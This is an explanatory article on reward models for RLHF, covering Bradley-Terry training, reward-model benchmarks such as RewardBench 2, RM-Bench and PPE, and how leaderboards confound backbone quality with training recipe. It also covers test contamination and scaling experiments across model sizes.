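# Separating reward-model quality from the strength of the base model

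## What a reward model is and what its benchmark score depends on

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a judgement of the answer's quality, usually a single number. Developers train it to agree with recorded preferences between answers. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, a second language model, called the policy, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Developers also use reward models without training the policy any further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

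Developers usually build a reward model by copying an existing language model and training the copy on labelled preferences, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The existing model is the backbone, and everything the developers add to it (the preference data, the training objective, the form of the output, the tuning choices) is the recipe. A high benchmark score can come from a good backbone, a good recipe or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to download, but it is a serious problem for a paper claiming that a new training method works better, because the method may have been tested on a better backbone.

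### From comparisons to scores

Each record of preference data holds a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Some labels come from people and the rest from other language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two such collections: the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the Skywork preference mix, 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

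The labels give an order and no magnitudes. To get from orders to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probability becomes

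$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

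The loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 3, 0.69 for a tie, and 3.05 for a gap of 3 in the wrong direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each pair changes the weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap change them very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

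The formula uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those scores does not change the probabilities or the loss, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 4.5 from another reward model. Benchmarks avoid this problem by counting how often a model gives the right answer the highest score.

The formula also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Nathan Lambert's RLHF textbook, lists ways they do not: preferences drift, depend on framing, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of single scores can represent. Because annotators also disagree with one another, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. Later benchmark designers have mostly looked for pairs in which one answer is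 demonstrably wrong.

### One new layer on an old model

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position in the text it reads, and its last layer converts that state into probabilities for the next word. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this last layer with a linear layer that maps the hidden state at the end of the answer to one number. The new layer takes up one line of the code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

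Nearly all of a reward model's parameters come from the backbone. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the new layer adds 4,096 weights (4,097 with a constant term), or about one parameter in two million.

That count understates what training can do, because training usually updates the backbone's weights as well as the new layer's. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which trained a reward model for text, images, video and audio, froze the parts that encode pictures and sound but updated the entire language-model decoder together with the scoring layer. So a recipe can change how the model represents an answer as well as how it computes a score from that representation. But most of the knowledge a scalar reward model can use about chemistry or Python was very probably in the backbone already. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, so the labels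 for 80,000 pairs carry at most 10 kilobytes. The answers contain far more information, but the loss does not train the model to reproduce them.

### Models that write their judgement

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. The simplest kind is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model that receives instructions, a prompt and two answers, writes a short comparison, and names the winner. To score an answer numerically, *Reward Auditor* (2025) takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token naming that answer as the winner. A prompted judge has no added weights and no preference training of its own, so its recipe consists of the instructions. Changing them can change the judge's accuracy even when the weights stay the same. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on pairs of correct and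 incorrect answers, and its mean accuracy was 0.68 with one set of instructions and 0.59 with another.

Other generative reward models are trained. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to list the differences between two answers, turn the ones that matter into criteria, apply the criteria, and pick a winner. The models first learned from 50,000 demonstrations written by a far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They then went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons, in which a judgement earned reward only if its verdict was right, and earned more the better its reasons matched reference evidence. This complicates the division of labour described above, because such training can pass on some of the ability of a second, stronger language model.

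According to Lambert's textbook, generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report a generative model with a higher average score than every scalar model in their table. But the table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar series that led RewardBench 2 when Malik and colleagues published that benchmark, so the comparison does not settle which type scores higher.

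### How four benchmarks keep score

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a set of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the chosen answer scores higher. Random scoring gets 50% of pairs right. The sections cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, with older preference test sets added at half weight. Some pairs are easy by construction. One subset compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and a reward model can get such pairs right by recognising the stronger model's style.

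*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent that. In most of its pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains a small error. Each answer comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the test compares every chosen version with every rejected version, making nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons where the styles match, "hard" accuracy on the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy on the three where the right answer does. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

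RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, each prompt has four answers, only one of them right, and the reward model must score that one highest, so chance is 25%. An accuracy of 60% on four answers therefore covers 47% of the distance from chance to perfect, while 70% on pairs, where chance is 50%, covers 40%. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Malik and colleagues tested generative models in two ways, having them pick the best of four answers or rate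 each answer from 1 to 10, and kept the better result.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers sampled from one model and checked automatically. Frick and colleagues use these answers to measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where chance is 50%. They also draw K of a prompt's 32 answers, take the one that the reward model scores highest, and record how often it is correct. Repeating this for K from 1 to 32 gives a best-of-K curve.

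### Why a right choice can take knowledge

Liu and colleagues give an example of such a pair. In one answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The other is identical except that it wrongly has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Both are fluent, polite and equally long, so a reward model needs some grasp of the physics to tell which is better, and a general sense of what people like in an answer doesn't help. The reward model they tried gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

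Judging mathematical answers also requires some knowledge of mathematics or an ability to follow the reasoning. RewardBench 2 includes a question about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and three of the four candidate answers call the triangle obtuse. To reject them, a reward model must know that an obtuse angle exceeds 90°, or at least follow the argument closely enough to find the error. Harder questions require more knowledge or better reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 picked the right answer from a pair only 53 to 63% of the time. Claude 3.5 had the highest GPQA score, 63%, but scored 86% on competition mathematics with the same instructions. These results are two years old and provide little evidence about current models, but it is hard to explain such a large gap within one judge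 by its preference for certain kinds of answers.

Reward-model benchmarks also test abilities other than knowledge. Checking an answer may take less knowledge than producing it, and wrong answers sometimes contain signs that they are wrong. When Malik and colleagues built their factuality questions, they found that wrong answers were harder to catch when a model had made the mistake unprompted than when it had been instructed to err, which suggests that reward models pick up traces of the instruction. Other domains require different abilities. Checking whether a response follows the instruction "Answer without the letter u" takes careful reading but no factual knowledge. Safety questions depend on where to draw the line between helping and refusing, which preference data can teach directly. An average over such domains mixes abilities that the backbone mostly supplies with habits that the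 recipe can instil, in proportions that the benchmark's designers chose.

### Three meanings of "better"

The score of a reward model on a benchmark $T$ is then a function of at least four things:

$$S_T = f_T(B, D, O, H),$$

where $B$ is the backbone, $D$ the preference data, $O$ the objective together with the form of the output, and $H$ the tuning: learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed. The last three make up the recipe.

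Published models tend to differ in several of these at once. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes two with 7 billion parameters. InternLM2-7B-Reward starts from InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT and was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs. Eurus-RM-7B starts from Mistral-7B and was trained on a different mixture, with an objective designed for reasoning. A gap between their scores therefore has at least three possible causes. Data can also raise a score without improving the model's judgement if it overlaps with the benchmark. The developers of the Skywork preference data removed 4,957 pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Tuning affects scores too. With the same backbone and data, Malik and colleagues got 63.5 on RewardBench 2 from one choice of learning rate and number of passes, and 49.8 from another.

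Someone who asks which reward model is better may want to know which one to use. For that purpose, the scores of the finished models are the right comparison, and it doesn't matter how much of a model's quality came from its base model.

A researcher with a new training method, or a company that intends to train a reward model on its own backbone, needs to compare two recipes on the same backbone to learn which adds more. Malik and colleagues' advice to take the recipe of a top-scoring model rather than its checkpoint also relies on this comparison. An untrained version of the same model is not a useful baseline, at least for scalar reward models, because its new scoring layer has random weights and so produces arbitrary scores and near-chance accuracy, however capable the backbone is.

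Someone about to spend money on preference data may want to know which backbone is the better starting point. To find out, they have to keep the recipe fixed while changing the backbone.

The answers can conflict. The example below uses invented accuracies for two backbones, one strong and one weak, and two recipes, P and Q.

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Strong backbone | 80 | 84 |
| Weak backbone | 70 | 74 |

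Suppose the team behind recipe P had access to the strong backbone and the team behind Q did not. Each team publishes one model, and a leaderboard shows P's at 80 and Q's at 74. Anyone choosing between these two models should take P's, even though Q is the better recipe by four points on either backbone. The best model in the table would be Q on the strong backbone, which nobody has trained. P's six-point lead consists of ten points from the backbone minus four from the recipe. Readers can't work this out from the leaderboard, because it shows only two of the four combinations of recipe and backbone. The same lead could also come from two points for the backbone and four for recipe P.

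Filling in the other two cells settles the question here only because the invented numbers are so regular. If the 84 were 77, Q would win by four points on the weak backbone and lose by three on the strong one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the recipe depends on the backbone. We could then say which recipe is better only for a given backbone.

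## What public leaderboards show and why they cannot separate the causes

Leaderboard results are observational data. Each team chose its own backbone and recipe, often for reasons that also affect the score, such as how much computing power it had or which backbone had worked well for others.

The table below gives 16 of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list in their revised RewardBench 2 paper. Their list has no backbone column, so the backbone entries below come from the models' names.

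| Reward model | Developer | Backbone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (generative) | Contextual AI | Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.1 |
| LMUnit (generative) | Contextual AI | Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 |
| PGRM | Databricks | not in the name | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | Google | undisclosed | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 78.4 |
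| QRM | Nicolai Dorka | Gemma 2 27B | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM | INF Tech | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 |
| RM-RB2 | Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | Skywork | Gemma 2 27B | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | Qwen3 4B | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 |
| URM | Lou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward | Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 |
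| RM-RB2 | Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 |
| LDL-Reward | Shikai Chen | Gemma 2 27B | 72.5 |

The other five are Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Claude models, a second release of the Gemma-based Skywork-Reward, and Llama-SARM-4B, with scores from 73.8 to 77.7. In September 2025 the latest addition to the official leaderboard, *reward-bench*, was PGRM, which is already in the table. The leaderboard belongs to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the RewardBench team works. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.5 for an experimental version of the top model trained on more data. The developers measured this themselves, but their score for the Qwen3 8B model, 78.2, is very close to the 78.4 in the table.

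### Grouping the rows by size

Backbone size seems to explain little of the ranking. The five models with 8-billion-parameter backbones average 76.5, the four on Gemma 2 27B average 75.1, and the two scalar models on Llama 3.1 70B average 76.3.

These averages are misleading because the list contains only high scorers. A model with a small backbone needs an unusually good recipe to make the list, but one with a large backbone doesn't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give scores of 71.8, 66.5 and 64.8 for three 8B models below the cut. Including them lowers the 8B average to 73.2, below the averages for both groups of larger models.

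Comparing models from one team removes some of the differences. Malik and colleagues' own models score 72.8 at 8B and 76.1 at 70B, a gain they say is to be expected because the larger base models are stronger. The 70B model does better on factuality, mathematics and ties, and slightly worse on the other three domains. The gap between sizes is smaller in one comparison on a different benchmark, RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports an average of 66.9 for Gemma 2 9B trained on the second release of the Skywork preference data, against 67.6 for Skywork's own 27B model.

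Liu, Zeng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from comparisons across sizes. Their 1.7B model beats another team's 70B model on five of seven benchmarks, which they take as a sign of how much data quality matters relative to the strength of the base model. The comparison shows that a new recipe on a small base model can beat an older recipe on a large one, but not how much the large base model contributed, because it doesn't include a large model trained with the new recipe.

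### Rows with the same backbone or the same recipe

Four models in the table use Llama 3.1 8B, and their scores range from 72.8 to 84.1. Since they share a backbone, most of that 11.3-point range must come from their recipes. This is probably the firmest causal conclusion the table supports, but it applies only to recipes as a whole. The first Skywork-Reward trained on 80,000 pairs and V2 on 26 million, and they also differed in labelling and tuning, so we can't tell from their scores which change mattered.

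The range also depends on one model. Without V2, the other three are within 1.1 points of each other. That doesn't show that recipes rarely matter, because these recipes overlap. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the developers of URM, Lou and colleagues, among the teams that adopted the Skywork data.

Scores also differ between base models when the recipe is fixed. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1 when built on Llama 3.1 8B and 78.4 when built on Qwen3 8B, with the same preference data, the same objective and about the same number of parameters. Nearly half of the gap comes from precise instruction following, where the scores are 66.3 and 50.0. The mathematics scores are almost equal, at 77.6 and 77.0. The Llama advantage does not hold at smaller sizes, where the Llama 3.2 3B version scores 74.7 and the Qwen3 4B version scores 75.5.

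Surprisingly, the older of the two 8B backbones wins by a wide margin. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) suggests that contamination may be part of the reason, through some interaction between Llama's original training data and the preference data. Wang puts Llama's lead at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, a test built from difficult reasoning and knowledge questions. In the Skywork paper's table, however, those gaps are for the experimental Llama model with extra data. With equal data, Llama's leads are still large, at 10.2 and 6.6 points.

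### Few backbones and missing combinations

Ai2's announcement, *RewardBench*, reports that the five highest-scoring models at the benchmark's launch in March 2024 descended from Yi, Llama 2 and Mixtral. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that by December 2024, half or slightly more of the top 30 entries used Llama 3.x models as backbones. The pattern persists in the models chosen for newer tests. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, names nine classifier-type reward models among those it evaluates, all derived from Llama or Mistral.

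The recipes are often similar too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. They cite their own first Skywork-Reward paper for that base model. If an entry starts from a Skywork reward model, its weights already reflect an earlier team's reward training, so it is unclear what counts as backbone and what counts as recipe.

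A simple model shows why clustering is a problem. Suppose that the score of recipe $j$ on backbone $i$ is a sum of separate contributions,

$$S_{ij} = \mu + b_i + r_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is a common level, $b_i$ the backbone's contribution, $r_j$ the recipe's, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. If a recipe appears on only one backbone, and that backbone appears with no other recipe, we can add five points to $b_i$ and subtract five from $r_j$ without changing any predicted score. The data then cannot favour one split over another. Separating the two contributions takes recipes that appear on several backbones and backbones that appear with several recipes, so that chains of comparisons connect the rows.

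The RewardBench 2 table allows some indirect comparisons between backbones, but they rest on little data. For example, no recipe in the table appears on both Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 27B, so they have to be compared through Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B scores 5.7 points lower than Llama with the V2 recipe, and Gemma scores 2.7 points higher than Llama with the first Skywork recipe, which makes Gemma the better backbone by an estimated 8.4 points. This estimate uses only four scores and assumes that a recipe adds the same amount to every backbone. If the V2 data suits Llama especially well, the estimate is wrong, and we can't check this from the table because no two of its recipes appear on the same two backbones.

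The older RewardBench leaderboard includes two recipes that were each used on the same two backbones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the September 2025 ranks of ten open models, all built on Llama 3 or Gemma 2. On Gemma 2 27B, QRM ranked third and the second release of Skywork-Reward ranked fourth. On Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork-Reward ranked eleventh and QRM twelfth. The two recipes were one place apart on each backbone, while changing the backbone moved Skywork-Reward by seven places and QRM by nine.

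This comparison doesn't establish that the backbone matters far more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues count QRM among the variants of their Gemma model that mainly alter the loss, so the two recipes are similar. The two backbones differ in family, and one is more than three times the size of the other. Ranks also don't show how many points separate the models.

### Test prompts in the training data

The best-documented overlap between training data and a reward-model benchmark involves the first Skywork collection. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert searched the collection for runs of at least seven words that also occur in RewardBench prompts. He found matches for 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts, 530 of them in the mathematics and code subsets. The main source of these matches was Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B wrote when given an empty chat template.

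Lambert guessed that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts. If he is right, test prompts may have appeared in both the backbone's training data and the preference data for Llama-based reward models, and cleaning the preference data would not remove them from the backbone's training data.

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues deleted the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both of their models with the same settings, the Llama model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the Gemma model's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspect that many of the deleted pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. The search for overlap matched only prompts. Llama wrote the answers in the Magpie pairs and another reward model ranked them, so a shared prompt did not mean the pair contained the benchmark's answers and labels.

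Other teams' data also overlaps with RewardBench. The Skywork team ran Lambert's script on two widely used collections and found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and 381 in Nectar. Their own cleaned release still matched 460 prompts, mostly through scattered overlaps that they considered harmless. The leaderboard's maintainers added a flag for models known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork data.

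Nobody outside the company can run such a search for Skywork-Reward-V2, because the developers have not released the preference data. Wang tried an indirect test. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, then scored five Skywork models again. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The experimental model with extra data lost 13.6 points, or about 21 questions, falling from 80.5 to 66.9. That put it below the ordinary V2 model on the same backbone, which got 70.1.

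Wang concludes that this model is substantially more overfitted to the JudgeBench knowledge questions than the other four, and leaves open the possibility that its developers gamed the benchmark, for instance by training on its data. But the result gives little support to the idea that contamination explains Llama's lead over Qwen3. With equal data, the Llama model lost 4.6 points and the Qwen3 model lost 5.9 when the instruction was removed, so Llama's lead on these questions grew slightly.

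### Tuning to one benchmark

A team can fit a benchmark without training on any of its prompts. If it trains many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score will come from luck and the peculiarities of the test. After releasing their first models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues refined their selection of preference pairs and raised their RewardBench score with the Gemma backbone from 93.8 to 96.8. They held the new models back for more testing and wrote that it was unclear whether the high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

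Malik and colleagues have some evidence that this happened across the field. They compared scores on the old and new RewardBench and found a weaker correlation for outside models than for models they had trained themselves. They say they did not tune the new benchmark's development to their own models, and they read the difference as a possible sign that outside developers had optimised for the old benchmark. But if the outside models cover a narrower range of scores, that alone would weaken the correlation.

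Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. Individual leaderboard scores fit this finding. LDL-Reward, built on Gemma 2 27B, scores 95.0 on RewardBench, 0.7 points above the second release of Skywork-Reward on the same backbone. On RewardBench 2 it scores 72.5, which is 2.8 points below Skywork-Reward.

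Researchers still use the original RewardBench to support claims about methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 93.6 for a new method on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 93.1 for Skywork-Reward on the same backbone. If every pair counted equally, that half-point gap would be about 15 pairs. The baseline figure comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. The database behind Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated. The lab's page for the successor by Malik and colleagues covers 188 models and lists that benchmark as unsaturated.

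Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Google and Anthropic don't disclose the full training data or the recipes for their judges, and developers of downloadable models can withhold their preference data too. Wang argues that the present system rewards secrecy, because overlap with a test can be detected only if a team publishes its data. Flagging contaminated entries then gives developers another reason to hide their data. Wang suggests labelling every entry by how much its developers have released, and keeping the test data of some benchmarks private.

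### When the ranking is enough

Someone choosing a finished reward model to select answers doesn't need to separate the causes. Lambert told VentureBeat, in *Your AI models are failing in production*, that people who select answers or filter data can use RewardBench 2 to find the best model for their domain and expect its performance to correlate with its score. Malik and colleagues tested this on 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark average and best-of-N performance. They are more cautious about using the scores to choose a reward model for training a policy, because a top scorer can do badly if it comes from a different lineage than the policy.

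For someone choosing a reward model, domain scores are often more useful than the overall rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth in the table but has the highest mathematics score, 89.8, compared with 77.6 for the model in first place. Points gained through contamination or tuning to the test may not carry over to the user's own prompts, so it would be useful to test the top model on a few hundred of those prompts, with answers of known quality, before adopting it.

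## Experiments that change only the size of the model

To separate the causes, researchers have to train reward models for that purpose. The simplest design is a size ladder, in which they train language models of several sizes from one family on the same preference data with the same objective, then measure how accuracy changes. Only the size of the backbone is supposed to change. Researchers often report the result as accuracy points gained per doubling of model size. Some ladders also vary the amount of preference data, so that developers can see whether a larger backbone or more labels would help more.

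### Two early ladders

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models at OpenAI, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Their training sets ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and about 1.1 with each doubling of the data. Over the full ranges, these rates add up to about 11 points for size and 3 for data.

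At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Their data came from crowdworkers who chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Accuracy on these helpfulness comparisons roughly followed

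$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm beside the formula, but elsewhere they put log 64 at about 4.2, which is true only of the natural logarithm. Doubling the model then adds 0.007 × ln 2, or 0.5 points, and doubling the data adds 0.015 × ln 2, or 1.0 points. In any base, a doubling of the data is worth 2.1 times as much as a doubling of the model.

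Model size matters more than data in the OpenAI study but less than data in the Anthropic one. The gains from data are nearly the same, at 1.1 and 1.0 points, so the studies differ almost entirely in the gain from size. To match the gain from doubling the model's size, a developer would need about 3.1 times as much data by the OpenAI figures and 1.4 times as much by Anthropic's.

### Why size helped less at Anthropic

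The preference data is at least part of the reason, because the same family of models can scale differently on different data. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the OpenAI summary comparisons, the regular trend disappeared. The learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters generated the data. The jump lies within the range of sizes that OpenAI tested, where it would raise the average gain per doubling.

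Noisy labels are another possible reason, because disagreement between labellers caps the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that a label names it with probability $q$, and that the reward model picks it with probability $a$. If the model's errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, the model agrees with the labels at the rate

$$A = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a.$$

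A perfect model scores only $q$, and any real improvement in $a$ shrinks by the factor $2q-1$ when we measure it against the labels.

Agreement between people gives a rough estimate of $q$. Two labellers who are each right with probability $q$ agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. OpenAI's labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, which gives a $q$ of about 0.83. The 72% agreement rate is not the ceiling, because both people make mistakes. Consistent with this, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority label of three people matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one person's label. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which gives a $q$ of about 0.755 if the two groups were equally reliable.

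On these estimates, measured gains shrink to 66% of their true size in the OpenAI data and to 51% in Anthropic's. This difference would turn a gain of 1.8 points into 1.4, so it explains only part of the drop to 0.5. The lower ceiling could also leave large models little room to improve. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 72%, less than four points below the ceiling. But a ceiling should flatten the curve among the largest models, and Bai and colleagues describe their trends as roughly log-linear. The 63% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from about 320 comparisons on which their reward models did worse than usual.

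The studies differ in other ways that could affect the gain from size. Anthropic's models had an extra round of training on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which are not included in $D$. Open-ended conversation also covers far more kinds of request than summarising Reddit posts does, so new comparisons may stay useful for longer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two studies, so how much each contributes to the disagreement is unknown.

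### When more data does not help a small model

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so human disagreement is much less of a limit. In *AceMath* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on right and wrong solutions to such problems. A program sorted the solutions by comparing their final answers with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini. To compare sizes, they trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, making one pass through the data.

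On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, models of every size improved steadily during training, and the larger ones reached higher accuracy. On three harder sets (Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test), the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made clear gains, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion barely improved however much data they were trained on.

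Anthropic's formula can't describe this interaction, because in the formula doubling $D$ adds the same amount for every $P$. The small models' progress on GSM8K shows that they did learn from the labels. But they probably couldn't follow a difficult solution well enough to find the error, and labeling a solution as wrong does little to teach that skill. The curves date from late 2024, and small models have improved since, so the size a model needs to benefit from extra data is very likely lower now.

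### Pairs of sizes

Several teams have released a reward model in only two sizes. The table gives four such pairs. In the first row, each model had to pick the best of eight solutions to questions from seven mathematics and science sets. The other three rows give RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues published.

| Reward models | Smaller | Larger | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, 7B and 72B | 67.4 | 69.5 | 0.6 |
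| RM-RB2, Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B and 70B | 72.8 | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B and 8B | 75.5 | 78.4 | 2.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 84.1 | 6.6 |

The last column ranges from 0.6 to 6.6, so accuracy does not increase with size at a single general rate. Even with the Skywork data and the same benchmark, doubling the model's size improves accuracy more than twice as much for Llama as for Qwen3. The two Llama backbones come from different releases, so the 9.4-point difference between them also includes the effect of anything else Meta changed.

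The averages also hide large differences between domains. Malik and colleagues' 70B model beats their 8B model in only three domains: ties (by 11.9 points), mathematics (8.2) and factuality (7.0). Its largest loss is 4.2 points on focus (whether an answer stays on topic). It also loses 2.5 points on precise instruction following, but that is only four of 160 prompts. In AceMath, the MMLU score rises from 80.8 with the 7B model to 87.0 with the 72B model, which accounts for over 40% of the total gain. The GSM8K score rises only from 96.7 to 97.2, but perfect selection would reach only 98.9, because sometimes all eight solutions are wrong.

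Two model sizes are too few to show whether the gains taper off, and with only one training run at each size, small differences could be due to luck. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer affected their results, so they trained each model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best. A second comparison gives the AceMath pair some support. When Liu and colleagues started from Qwen's own mathematics models instead of theirs, the score rose from 66.9 at 7B to 69.1 at 72B, a gain of 2.2 points compared with 2.1 for the original pair.

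### Labels from a larger reward model

A large reward model can also replace human labellers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treated the scores of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the truth and used them to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. Each trained model then selected the best of $N$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70B model scored the selections. Each model's result was its highest average gain at any tested $N$ up to 8,192.

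At all three sizes, the gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula is motivated by a limit on the possible gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If the true qualities of $n$ answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of them is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The labels therefore can't support a gain that grows faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$, however good the training method is.

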